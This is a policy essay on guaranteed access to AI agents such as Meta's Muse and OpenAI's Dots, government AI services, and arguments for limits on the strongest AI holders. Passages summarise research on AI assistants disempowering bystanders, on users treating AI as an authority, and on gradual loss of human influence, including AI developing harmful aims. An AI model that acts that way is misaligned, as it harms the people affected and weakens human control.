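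More compute would also improve the quality of results, not just their quantity. Zuckerberg reassures readers about criminals on this basis, because he expects defenders with more compute to get significantly more intelligence out of the same models. A landlord who outbids his tenants for compute would have the same advantage over them. The thought experiments therefore depend on a rough equality that his terms of access would not produce. Those terms guarantee everyone some superintelligence but don't limit how much more a rich person or company can have.

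### Muse and Dots

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, for instance to lower a bill or sell a car for more. It runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud, and keeps working after the user closes the app. Muse has a free version and subscriptions at $20 or $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free version should be enough for the vast majority of users.

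Users choose which apps Muse can access and what it can do in them, such as whether it can only read their email or also send messages. A separate agent called Sentinel controls Muse's internet access, and allows an action, blocks it or asks the user. Muse needs approval before sensitive steps such as sending an email or buying something. Axios reports that users can limit a permission to a single task, transaction or period of time, and that Meta lets Muse proceed with low-risk tasks the user has already authorised. Meta's executives worry that people who must approve every small step will start approving them without looking. Meta has also promised a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's data.

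More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by 21 October, and a quarter of them used it daily, according to Zuckerberg (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from some weeks after the launch, when just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week and just over 4 million used it in some way. Meta is building enough capacity to serve more than a billion people within a few years (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*).

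So far people mostly use Muse for shopping, with an average purchase of more than $200. Wang is probably right that the free version is good enough for that, but it may not be good enough for a contested use such as a lawsuit. Zuckerberg told analysts that Muse would stay free unless people wanted more tokens or more advanced models, so paying customers will be able to get a better agent and use it more.

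Osmonbekov reports that Meta is working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let shoppers' agents deal directly with sellers' agents. The quality of each agent could then affect the price. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, so it would have an interest in making the sale as well as in saving the shopper money. Other businesses don't want to deal with agents at all. The restaurant-booking service Resy, for instance, has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use agents.

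OpenAI introduced its own agents, Dots, on 29 September. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the announcement, a Dot has its own computer in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and ran at launch on GPT-6 Astra, then the company's top model. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says a Dot can, for example, notice that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal, watch several websites for flats within a budget, or request a refund once the user approves. The first two would improve a person's outside option with her internet provider or landlord. In the United States, users can also approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT, according to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026).

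Dots have no free version. At first, only subscribers paying at least $100 a month could use them, but the $20 plan has also included them since 2 December, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of users.

The entry price fell from $100 to $20 in nine weeks, which is good evidence for Zuckerberg's view that powerful agents can spread quickly. OpenAI credits improvements in efficiency. In November it began sending some of the Dots' tasks to models that use less computing power than GPT-6 Astra. It estimates that one of its newer models, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as Astra to run on demanding everyday tasks.

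But OpenAI was expanding its most expensive plans at the same time. It announced a $500 monthly plan on the day it launched Dots (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). A month later, it doubled the allowance for Work and Codex, its agents for office tasks and programming, on its $100 and $500 plans (OpenAI, 2026, *ChatGPT release notes*). Cheaper AI therefore raised both the minimum and the maximum access available to users.

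Muse and Dots run on their makers' systems. Daly objects that billions of people using agents from one company, on its infrastructure and under its rules, would depend on that company more than ever. Open-source models are a partial answer. On the day of Zuckerberg's essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer, and announced that developers would get access to a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, whom Chan and Ortutay quote, agrees with Zuckerberg that shared open-source AI can help protect voting systems and benefits against AI hackers. But he thinks only Meta would gain if everyone used its systems, even open-source ones, and he wants as much competition as possible.

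### Compared with no help at all

The best reply to the objections about inequality is that people are already very unequal. Large companies have lawyers and security teams, and many of the people they deal with have neither. Zuckerberg mentions the imbalance of skills and resources in today's litigation but could have made much more of it. A free agent that is clearly worse than a company's may still be far better than what most people have now.

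The reply is hardly needed for uncontested uses. Zuckerberg points out that extra tutoring is now available mainly to children whose parents can pay for it. Many of his other examples are also uncontested, such as an agent that comments on his workouts and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. The psychologist Sherry Turkle, whom Osmonbekov interviewed, doubts that people want to delegate such things, since most are looking for ways to spend more time with their children.

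In contested uses, the reply works better for some people than for others. In the earlier model, the landlord's paid agent raises his effort from 3 units to 103. A tenant who had no help, and so never won, now puts in 10 units with her free agent and wins about 9% of the time. She has gained even though the landlord's lead has grown from 3 units to 93. A tenant who could already manage 1 unit on her own sees her chance of winning fall from 25% to 10%, even with the free agent, and might reasonably feel that AI has made her weaker.

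Yet the landlord's agent weakened her, not the free one. He would presumably buy his whether or not she had one, and without hers she would win less than 1% of the time. Compared with that, the guarantee helps both tenants. It probably also helps many people who now contest nothing, such as tenants in England, almost none of whom challenge a rent increase if Loosemore's rough estimate is right. This is a good argument for a free agent, but it does not support Zuckerberg's claim that the balance of power would favour individuals, because the landlord in this example still wins at least nine times out of ten.

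## The case for a basic AI service below the frontier

Some advocates of universal access promise much less than Zuckerberg. They want everyone to have useful AI, much as nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, but they accept that most people won't have access to the strongest systems. Such a service would cost less than Altman's compute share, and several governments have started to provide one.

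### The "Right to AI"

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, proposed a "Right to AI" in *To get AI right, it should be a right* (2025). He compares AI to electricity and clean water, and argues that nobody should be locked out of modern life because they can't afford it. The right would make useful, free tools widely available, but would not guarantee "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". The tools should also keep improving, he argues, and people should be able to switch providers and take their data and preferences with them. He doesn't say who would pay, but he points out that most OpenAI users already use a free version, so he may expect companies to keep funding free versions themselves.

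The word "unmediated" is ambiguous. It could mean that people may use the best system as long as its developer screens their requests, or that they may not use it at all.

In January 2026, Lehane again proposed free access to basic tools, as Jones (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*. By April, OpenAI was proposing affordable access instead. Its paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* includes among its twenty ideas the Right to AI, which OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarises as "affordable, widespread availability and training". According to a passage that Gardels reproduces in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, some systems may need controls for safety, but taking part in the economy should not depend on having the most powerful models. The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published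 in June supports "affordable access to useful AI" and mentions that ChatGPT has a free version, but it does not specify who would pay for access or what minimum standard the service should meet.

The April paper also calls for AI to give everyone "real influence" in their jobs, as buyers and sellers, and in democratic politics. This is a much more demanding aim than supplying electricity. Rich and poor households get the same voltage, from a company that usually has to connect them and often at a price that a regulator has approved. Rich households may use more electricity, but they can't buy a better kind. The right OpenAI proposes comes with no supplier that has a duty to serve and no standard of quality, and the rich can buy better AI.

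A basic service could still be very useful to people who now have no help. Tech Policy Press' *To avoid a tokenocracy, ensure popular access to AI systems* notes that having a representative lowers a person's chance of deportation by 35 percentage points in US removal proceedings. It also cites a study by the Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko, in which law professors preferred AI answers to complex legal questions over other professors' answers 75% of the time. Lawyers do more than answer questions, so a chatbot is unlikely to provide the full 35-point reduction, but even a fraction of it would matter a great deal to someone facing deportation alone.

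### Malta, Estonia and South Korea

Under a programme that began in May 2026, Malta buys its residents a year of an existing AI product, either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft Copilot, if they first complete an online course from the University of Malta (heise online, *Malta's residents can use OpenAI or Microsoft AI for free*). The ChatGPT offer is open to everyone aged 14 and over (NDTV, *OpenAI ChatGPT Plus for everyone*), and applicants need an account with the national online identity system (Min, 2026, *Malta offers free ChatGPT Plus access to its citizens*).

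ChatGPT Plus normally costs €23 a month, so subscriptions for half of Malta's roughly 574,000 residents would cost about €79 million a year at list price. The government presumably pays much less, but neither it nor OpenAI appears to have published the price or how many people have signed up. Participants get the same plan as paying subscribers for a year, which is more than a basic service. After that they have to pay or go back to the free version, perhaps just when they have come to rely on the better one.

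Estonia started with schools through AI Leap, a partnership between the state and private companies. The programme set out to give about 20,000 upper-secondary students and 3,000 teachers an educational version of ChatGPT from September 2025, and planned to add vocational schools and another 38,000 students a year later. Learning is mostly an uncontested use, and the programme reaches people only through schools, so it doesn't help a pensioner in a dispute with her bank.

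South Korea has the most ambitious plan. Its "AI for All" services will open to the whole population on 15 December 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). Three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, will each offer a free chatbot and agents that help people find and apply for public services. *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, an official announcement, gives the government's reasons: foreign companies strictly limit their free versions and could raise prices or withdraw a service at any time, and the government wants to narrow the digital divide. Democracy at Work's *Everyone's AI* cites a survey in which 59% of the population had used AI, but only 32% of older, poorer and other digitally vulnerable people had.

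Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* that SK Telecom's group will offer agents that people can reach by phone call or text message. In Sharp and colleagues' terms, this makes agents available to people who could not have used an app, and few other schemes attempt this.

Officials explained in July that the promise of free, unlimited use covers only the services' essential functions, and that companies may charge for specialised or advanced features or show advertising with them, according to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*. At least half of the AI in each service must come from independently developed Korean models, and at least 30% from Korean models made by other companies. Operators may use foreign models only for things that Korean models do badly, such as very difficult reasoning. Industrial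 policy may therefore keep the services somewhat below the frontier, regardless of the safety arguments.

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet that the service had reached 90% of the performance of foreign paid versions and would be finished around the end of 2027 (송, 2026, *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*). That figure means little without knowing how performance was tested. A model could score 90% as well as its rival on a broad set of questions and still fail most of the hardest ones, and a lawsuit might depend on those.

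Capacity may limit the service more than quality does, especially if the government promises unlimited agents, which need far more computing power than unlimited chat. The government is lending the three groups 512 Nvidia B200 chips this year. Nam (2026, *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*) calculates that half that number could serve about 18.4 million people a day, if each person asked four questions, each answer took 500 tokens and peak demand was six times the average. On those assumptions, all 512 chips could serve nearly 37 million. If an agent instead needed 200,000 tokens a day to work through someone's benefit claims and appeals, a hundred times as many as the four answers, the same chips could serve fewer than 400,000 people, less than 1% of the population. Nam's calculation also assumes a model with 70 billion parameters, whereas SK Telecom's main model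 has 688 billion (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). The operators will also provide their own chips, and the state may lend a different number next year.

From 2027 the state will also pay part of the running costs. According to Democracy at Work, this support ends on 31 December 2030 and the operators must find their own revenue, and the ministry has pointed to the data in users' prompts as a source. President Lee Jae Myung has suggested a "data dividend" that would reward people for using the service more, because their use makes it better. This would at least recognise that users give something in return. Nobody knows yet how many people will want the service, since only people involved in running it have been able to try it so far. Kakao is aiming for 5 million monthly users by December and 10 million by the end of 2027.

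### Public computing for researchers

Governments also provide compute directly, but almost entirely to institutions. South Korea will have 16,832 advanced chips for public purposes in 2027, according to *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"⋯KTX 예매 등 AI 에이전트 연계* (최, 2026). They will go to developers of national AI models, government projects, companies, universities and research institutes. The agency in charge plans to reserve the right to reclaim chips from any recipient that uses 20% or less of their capacity for the first two months and does not improve.

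American programmes work in a similar way. The National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024, gives computing time, data and access to models to researchers and educators whose applications succeed. Empire AI, a consortium of universities in New York State with more than $400 million in public and private money, runs a computing centre in Buffalo for its members' research. Neither would give a tenant computing time to fight her eviction, though she might benefit if researchers used their computing time to build a free legal model or expose bias in a commercial one.

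These programmes show that access to strong systems can depend on purpose instead of wealth. OpenAI has asked the federal government for a "National Frontier AI Access Allocation" for researchers, while its Right to AI offers other people something useful and affordable. A government could extend frontier access to legal aid offices, tenants' unions and consumer groups, whose staff could use it on behalf of clients who have only a basic service at home. Vetting a few thousand organisations would also be much easier than vetting fifty million people.

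### The safety argument for a limit

Any capability that everyone has is also available to criminals. If one person in 100,000 would use a powerful system to attack others, a service for South Korea's 52 million people would reach about 520 potential attackers. OpenAI's June agenda warns that the most advanced models can create risks related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Giving that many potential attackers an ability that could kill thousands of people would be far too dangerous, even if everyone else used it only for good.

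The best experiment in biology on how much AI helps an attacker found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks resembled steps in producing a virus. About 5% of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, against about 7% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but these differences could also be due to chance.

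This is good evidence that the public models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't show the same for later models, which are much more capable. So few people finished in either group that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. Somebody with laboratory training might also gain more from the newer models than a novice would. The result is even weaker evidence about hacking, because an AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, whereas a biologist still has to do the work by hand.

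If only some abilities are dangerous, a developer could try to weaken those and distribute the rest. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement, probably because much of hacking skill is ordinary programming and reasoning. And since Moonshot has published the parameters, others can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

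For most people, this is still a better limit than a weaker model would be. A tenant appealing a rent increase loses nothing if her agent is bad at breaking into computers. People who defend computers do lose something, but some developers release strong cybersecurity models only to them.

### Who decides on the limit

Safety cannot justify every difference between a basic and a premium service. Someone planning an attack can pay $20 or even $500 a month, so a restriction that disappears on payment mostly affects people with little money. Such a restriction may still be a fair way to cover costs, but then the public should decide how much to spend on the basic service, as it does with schools. A limit meant for safety would apply at every price and depend on who the user is or what they are trying to do. OpenAI's proposals do not clearly separate safety limits from limits that cover costs.

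Whoever sets the limit decides how much power everyone else may have. If a company can declare a capability too dangerous for the public while using it in its own business, it gains an advantage over everyone who depends on the basic service, even if its fears are sincere. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) uses Lehane's phrase for a different right, under which the people AI affects would help to "shape, critique, and govern" it. People with this right could challenge the limit, whereas Lehane's version would give them the service but no say over the limit. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026), Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, says that OpenAI's April paper deserves to be taken seriously, but that OpenAI is "the most interested party" in the debate and should not also be the one to end it.

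Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, is harsher and regards the paper as marketing in the form of policy. Its Right to AI proposal is for governments to consider subsidising access to the kind of product OpenAI sells, and is followed immediately by public support for the energy that AI companies need. He also notes that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits and reports of safety incidents, and created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, startups and community groups. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024 after OpenAI lobbied him to. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected to the details, or to regulation by a single state, more than to the bill's aims.

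A proposal can serve its author and still be good policy. The conflict of interest matters more for deciding how good the free service should be, because a company that also sells a premium version wants the free one to attract people without being so good that they stop paying. If governments subsidised access, they could reduce this problem by giving people vouchers that any qualifying provider would accept, which would fit Lehane's own call for choice and easy switching.

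OpenAI describes its ideas as "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and reports receiving more than 400 responses. It has offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models. More substantially, its June agenda supports California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to be more open about safety. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom Goldman quotes, had accused OpenAI of trying to undermine SB 53 during the legislative debate. The company's support is therefore a real change, but it came after both laws had passed, and OpenAI wants a federal framework to eventually replace such state rules.

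OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says "a broad distribution of power will help lead to a better future" and calls for public oversight. The April paper suggests audits of the most dangerous models and structured ways for the public to influence how developers design and align AI. Salvaggio replies that OpenAI could start consulting the public tomorrow without waiting for a government. But consultation would leave the final decision with the company. A legislature could go further and treat AI more like electricity. It could require the basic service to handle a rent appeal or a benefit claim as reliably as the premium one, and make any company that withholds a capability on safety grounds show its evidence to a regulator.

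## The case that a minimum cannot replace limits at the top

A law could require an excellent basic service for everybody and still let companies, governments and rich people have as much AI as they could pay for. Some critics think such a law would miss the main problem. Put as strongly as possible, their argument runs:

1. Power over other people is partly relative. What a person can achieve in a conflict depends on the other side's abilities as well as her own.
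2. A guaranteed minimum raises everyone's absolute capacity but leaves the ratio between the weakest and the strongest alone, because it doesn't stop the strongest from gaining just as much or more.
3. Whoever supplies the minimum keeps control of it, and can change, ration or withdraw it.
4. A minimum without limits on the strongest therefore leaves people dependent on them, even if it makes people much better off.

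Free personal agents can be very useful even if this argument is correct, so evidence that people like their agents or save money with them doesn't refute it.

### Positional goods

In "More on Positional Goods" (2004), Harry Brighouse calls a good positional if its absolute value to its holders depends on how much they have compared with others. He and Adam Swift developed the idea in "Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods" (2006). "Priority and Position" (Freiman 2014) gives the example of a race in which some runners start ahead of others. Moving every starting gate forward by ten metres does not help the runners at the back.

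When people use computing capacity against each other, what matters is how much each side has relative to the other. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, cites reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, or about 17.5% each on average. Suppose the world's eight billion people shared another 10% equally. Each of the four companies would then have, on average, 14 billion times as much as one person. If total capacity grew tenfold and the shares stayed the same, everyone would have ten times as much, but the ratio would not change. If people had a fixed allowance instead of a share, the ratio would rise to 140 billion to one. A company could use many of its machines in any dispute it cared about, although it would not use all of them against one person.

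The second premise holds only where the stronger side's capacity grows at least as fast as the weaker side's, though a guaranteed minimum doesn't prevent that.

Brighouse and Swift think positional competition is more common than it looks. Health is valuable in itself, but a healthy person can also outwork her rivals for a job. Some uses of AI that seem uncontested are similar. A free tutor may teach a girl algebra very well, but if she then applies for one of 100 places at a medical school, her chances also depend heavily on how good the other applicants' tutors are.

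People who don't value equality for its own sake still have a reason to support limits on positional goods. Taking something away from the best-off often helps nobody, but taking away a positional good improves the position of everyone behind them. The philosopher Devon Cass explains that this reason therefore also applies to people who care only about the worst-off, or about whether everyone has enough. But Brighouse adds that many goods are only partly positional, and that people can lose ground in a competition while becoming better off overall. For example, a drug company could use its computers against a patient in court, but it may also use them to find the medicine that saves her life.

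Limited experimental evidence suggests that helping one person can weaken another without anyone intending it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an AI assistant serving one user in small, computer-generated grid worlds that also contained a bystander. The assistant reduced the bystander's ability to act in between 27% and 96% of these worlds, and the result depended strongly on the assistant's goal and capabilities. The worlds are too simple to show how often this happens in ordinary life.

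### Kind masters

A company that hosts free AI agents may treat its users very well, but the users might still be unfree. The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, which *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) applies to AI, explains why. Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree because the master could start whipping him tomorrow, and the slave will probably take care not to displease the master.

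Suppose a user relies on Meta's agent, Muse, for her job search and her finances. Muse has never refused her a request, but Meta can change or close her account whenever it likes. She may therefore hesitate to use Muse to organise a campaign against Meta.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains that the only remedies for domination are to curb the master's arbitrary power or to make people less dependent on him, so Pettit does not recommend looking for a kinder master. A law could curb a company's power by requiring it to give notice and reasons, and to allow an appeal, before it restricts someone's agent. Easy switching between providers would reduce dependence. Neither remedy requires a smaller company, so the third premise supports limits on what suppliers may do more clearly than limits on their size.

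Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, similarly argues from European human rights law that concentration does not in itself violate anyone's rights. He sees the greatest danger where people need a service to take part in economic or social life, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to get those decisions reviewed. By this standard, a large provider that people can easily leave may be less dangerous than a small one they depend on and can't easily replace.

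Some philosophers object that domination is only an obscure name for the risk of interference. They would say that Meta's users have little to complain about if the company is very unlikely to misuse its position. Pettit replies that it matters why the risk is low. A guarantee meant to last for decades will have to survive several changes of chief executive, and the current one's good intentions cannot bind successors the way a rule can.

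The same theory also supports providing a minimum. Hamilton notes that theorists have used it to argue for a universal basic income. Someone with an income can leave a bad employer. Similarly, a tenant with a free AI agent depends less on her landlord, but she depends more on the company that hosts the agent. That may be a good exchange, since the company has no interest in her flat, but it is a bad one if her dispute is with the company.

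### What the critics propose

In her response to Zuckerberg's essay, Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, objects that he would hand out agents while a few companies kept the compute and decided who got how much. She draws on the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who wanted governments to stay out of electronic publishing but thought that publishers' freedom might require regulating the owners of the infrastructure.

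She suggests common-carrier duties, which would require data centre owners to serve all customers on fair terms, as railways and telephone companies had to. A cloud company could not then turn away a legal aid group for suing it. But some customers could still buy far more computing than others, just as a railway that charges everyone the same price per tonne carries far more for a steelworks than for a baker.

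Goodman also proposes "civic compute credits". Companies that build data centres would have to set aside some capacity for nonprofits, local governments and educational institutions, much as American cable companies had to set aside channels for public use. These credits are a guaranteed minimum for organisations, so she objects to leaving minimums to the companies' discretion rather than to minimums in general. She also wants companies to disclose how much capacity they control, what they charge and who gets it, including how much they keep for themselves. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the gap between the strongest and everyone else is growing.

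The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders consider the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies the greatest risk facing society. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), they call for limits on corporate power, regulation by US states, a tax on AI computation and public financing of election campaigns. They also support "Public AI", meaning systems developed under public control and for public benefit.

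Schneier and Sanders give the example of Saline township in Michigan, a town of 3,000 people whose officials voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, the town settled, and the project is going ahead. A good AI lawyer might have helped the town, but the developers could have bought a better one. Schneier and Sanders also point out that political groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on a congressional primary in New York. If companies can influence elections, they can also influence the laws that set a guaranteed minimum.

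They think, though, that demand for data centres may fall as models become small enough to run on people's own computers and phones. This counts against the third premise, because a supplier can't ration or withdraw a model that its user already has on their own device.

The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) is more radical and calls for progress that does not put AI at the centre. The institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". One of its examples is surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to set individual prices for groceries, taxi rides or flats. A personal agent might find its user a better price, but a ban on surveillance pricing would also protect people who have no agent or a bad one.

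The AI Now Institute recommends breaking up big companies, setting bright-line rules against the most harmful uses of AI and, above all, organising workers. Unions may restrain employers today, but a strike works only while employers need the strikers, so this remedy may not last. In 2025 the institute also doubted that AI worked well or had profitable uses. Those doubts have held up poorly, but its argument about power doesn't depend on them and becomes more urgent as AI gets more capable.

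Few of these proposals would cap how much AI the strongest actors can have. Most would restrict what those actors do with it or create an alternative to them. Breaking up the largest companies would shrink them, but each piece could still be billions of times stronger than any one user. Competition among agent makers might not help much either, because new AI companies depend on the largest firms for computing and access to customers, according to the AI Now Institute.

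### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence even if nobody set out to take it. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to function. Someone can buy coffee every morning because farmers, shippers and baristas work for wages, and because she earns wages herself. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour.

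If AI does most of the work, both reasons weaken. Companies that insist on human workers and human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and states face similar pressure from rival states. People also can't count on one system to correct another, because a company that grows rich by replacing workers can use its money to influence laws and public opinion, making it easier to replace more of them.

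A guaranteed income would not preserve people's influence on the economy. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future of "relative disempowerment", in which people remain wealthy but gradually lose that influence. Suppose consumers now spend 70 units in an economy of 100. If their spending doubles to 140 while the economy grows to 1,400, they are twice as rich, but their share of demand has fallen from 70% to 10%. Most of the economy then serves other purposes, such as building more data centres, and companies have much less reason to care what people want. The state would also gain leverage over citizens who depend on its payments.

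Personal agents might help, and Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that can advocate for people and keep up with the competition. But a later essay by Kulveit, *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), argues that such delegates would help only at the margin, because companies and states would have them too and could spend far more on theirs. Today, someone who sues a large company can sometimes outsmart it, because the company is limited by the thinking of its cleverest employees. With AI, the company could buy much better thinking than that person could.

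Kulveit expects people to lose power to companies even if their agents are as smart as the companies' agents. A company's agents share information and pursue the same goal, while the agents of a million customers serve people who want different things. One customer wants a refund, another wants lower prices, and a third wants the company to survive because she owns its shares. He concludes that people would also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

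Agents may not always represent their users well either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that some users treated the AI as an authority. Assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that involved the users' values, and the users appeared to follow them word for word. This pattern became more common over time in user feedback data, for unclear reasons. The study does not prove that these users ended up worse off, but a person who does whatever her agent suggests has gained little control over her own life, even if the agent wins all her disputes.

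Others doubt the theory itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A more detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. Power would then concentrate in a few people instead of slipping away from everybody, unless AI systems developed harmful aims of their own. The reply also argues that an AI representing each person's political interests could fix many of the problems of overseeing an AI-run government, and that society could respond to problems as they emerged, with help from powerful AI.

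This is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity might lose control, but it does little to weaken the case for limits at the top. Someone who owns no capital will hardly care whether she has lost her influence to machines or to a few rich people. Limits also look more promising against a few people, whom a law can bind, than against competition that nobody controls.

Limits could also improve personal agents. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) suggests that governments require AI developers to let outside companies adapt their models. A tenant could then have a company she trusted adapt her agent to her interests, and the developer would not have to publish the model, which would let anyone misuse it.

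### Arguments against limits

An authority strong enough to restrain the largest AI companies might itself become dangerous. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, warns in an essay quoted by Binance that a government's "power to ruin you" is far greater than any corporation's. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies* describes one of his alternatives, building products that work with a dominant company's systems without its permission. An example would be an agent that booked tables through Resy against Resy's wishes.

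The entrepreneur Andy Konwinski also worries about private authorities. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he criticises an Anthropic policy that could secretly make its AI less helpful to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy, but he objects that the company ever thought the decision was its to make. He also fears that limiting access to the best models for safety leaves a few companies in charge of the technology. He proposes helping others catch up through a research commons with enough compute to work at the frontier.

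The danger a regulator poses depends a good deal on the kind of limit it enforces. An official who decides case by case which companies may buy chips has the sort of power Pettit warns against, unless courts or citizens can control how the official uses it. A rule that every large data centre must publish its prices leaves officials much less discretion.

Peter Goettler, who heads the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that rules based on model size or computing power favour large companies over newcomers. Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this in *AI #132 Part 2*, and a rule that applies only above a high threshold spares small developers. Rules that apply to everybody are more likely to have the effect Goettler describes, because large companies can more easily afford the lawyers.

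Limits may also do people more harm than good. Freiman imagines a policy that holds back the best-educated. It opens five jobs to people with less education but prevents the creation of six others they could have had, leaving the people it was meant to help one job worse off. A cap on compute could do something similar if it delayed medicines or cheaper services. Restrictions in one country might also let another take the lead. Kulveit and colleagues concede that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least power. They add that the more value a limit sacrifices, the harder companies will try to get around it, and they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. These objections are strong against a cap on compute but much weaker against disclosure or fair terms of access, which would probably sacrifice little value.

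A minimum can also arrive sooner than limits at the top. More than 10 million people set up Muse in about six weeks. By contrast, the US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and didn't win a ruling until August 2024. It then asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and the judge refused in September 2025. People facing eviction now can't wait that long. But a minimum that comes first may make limits harder to introduce later, because millions of people who rely on a company's free agent may oppose any rule that threatens to interrupt it.

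Finally, some gaps may do no harm once people have enough. Freiman argues that wealth and education are less positional than Brighouse and Swift believe, because growth can help people who have less even if their rank stays the same. For example, a richer society has more clubs, professions and sports in which people can earn respect, and a philosopher doesn't lose standing when a doctor publishes in a medical journal. But Freiman's stock example of a positional good is political power, since doubling everyone's votes gives nobody more influence. His argument therefore applies better to goods that people enjoy than to power over others.

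Even in a conflict, though, a large advantage in computing power is sometimes useless. Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a person can cancel out an advantage of 14 billion to one by making her key 34 bits longer, unless the attacker finds a flaw in the encryption method. Most disputes have no defence this easy, but where one exists, giving it to everybody may be better than limiting the attacker.

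### What evidence could settle

Part of the disagreement is about values. Anyone who accepts Pettit's account will object to depending on a generous company even if it never abuses its position, and no experiment could prove them wrong. But the two sides also disagree about several questions of fact:

1. Is the gap between the free service and the strongest systems growing? Evaluators could test both on the same tasks every few months, if developers gave them access to unreleased models.
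2. How much does a gap of a given size change the outcome of a dispute? Researchers could give one side of a simulated negotiation or lawsuit the same agent every time, and the other side better and better ones. If the weaker side's results level off at an acceptable point, a good minimum may be enough. Kulveit and his colleagues began experiments on how AI systems bargain but had to give up nearly all of them for lack of money.
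3. Can many people's agents act together? An experiment could match a thousand agents with different users against a thousand equally capable agents that all work for one company.
4. How hard is it to leave a supplier? Researchers could move volunteers from one agent to another and measure how much time, data and quality of service they lose.
5. What do limits cost? Economists could compare prices, investment and access to new models in places that adopt a particular limit with those in similar places that don't, and check how many companies evade it.

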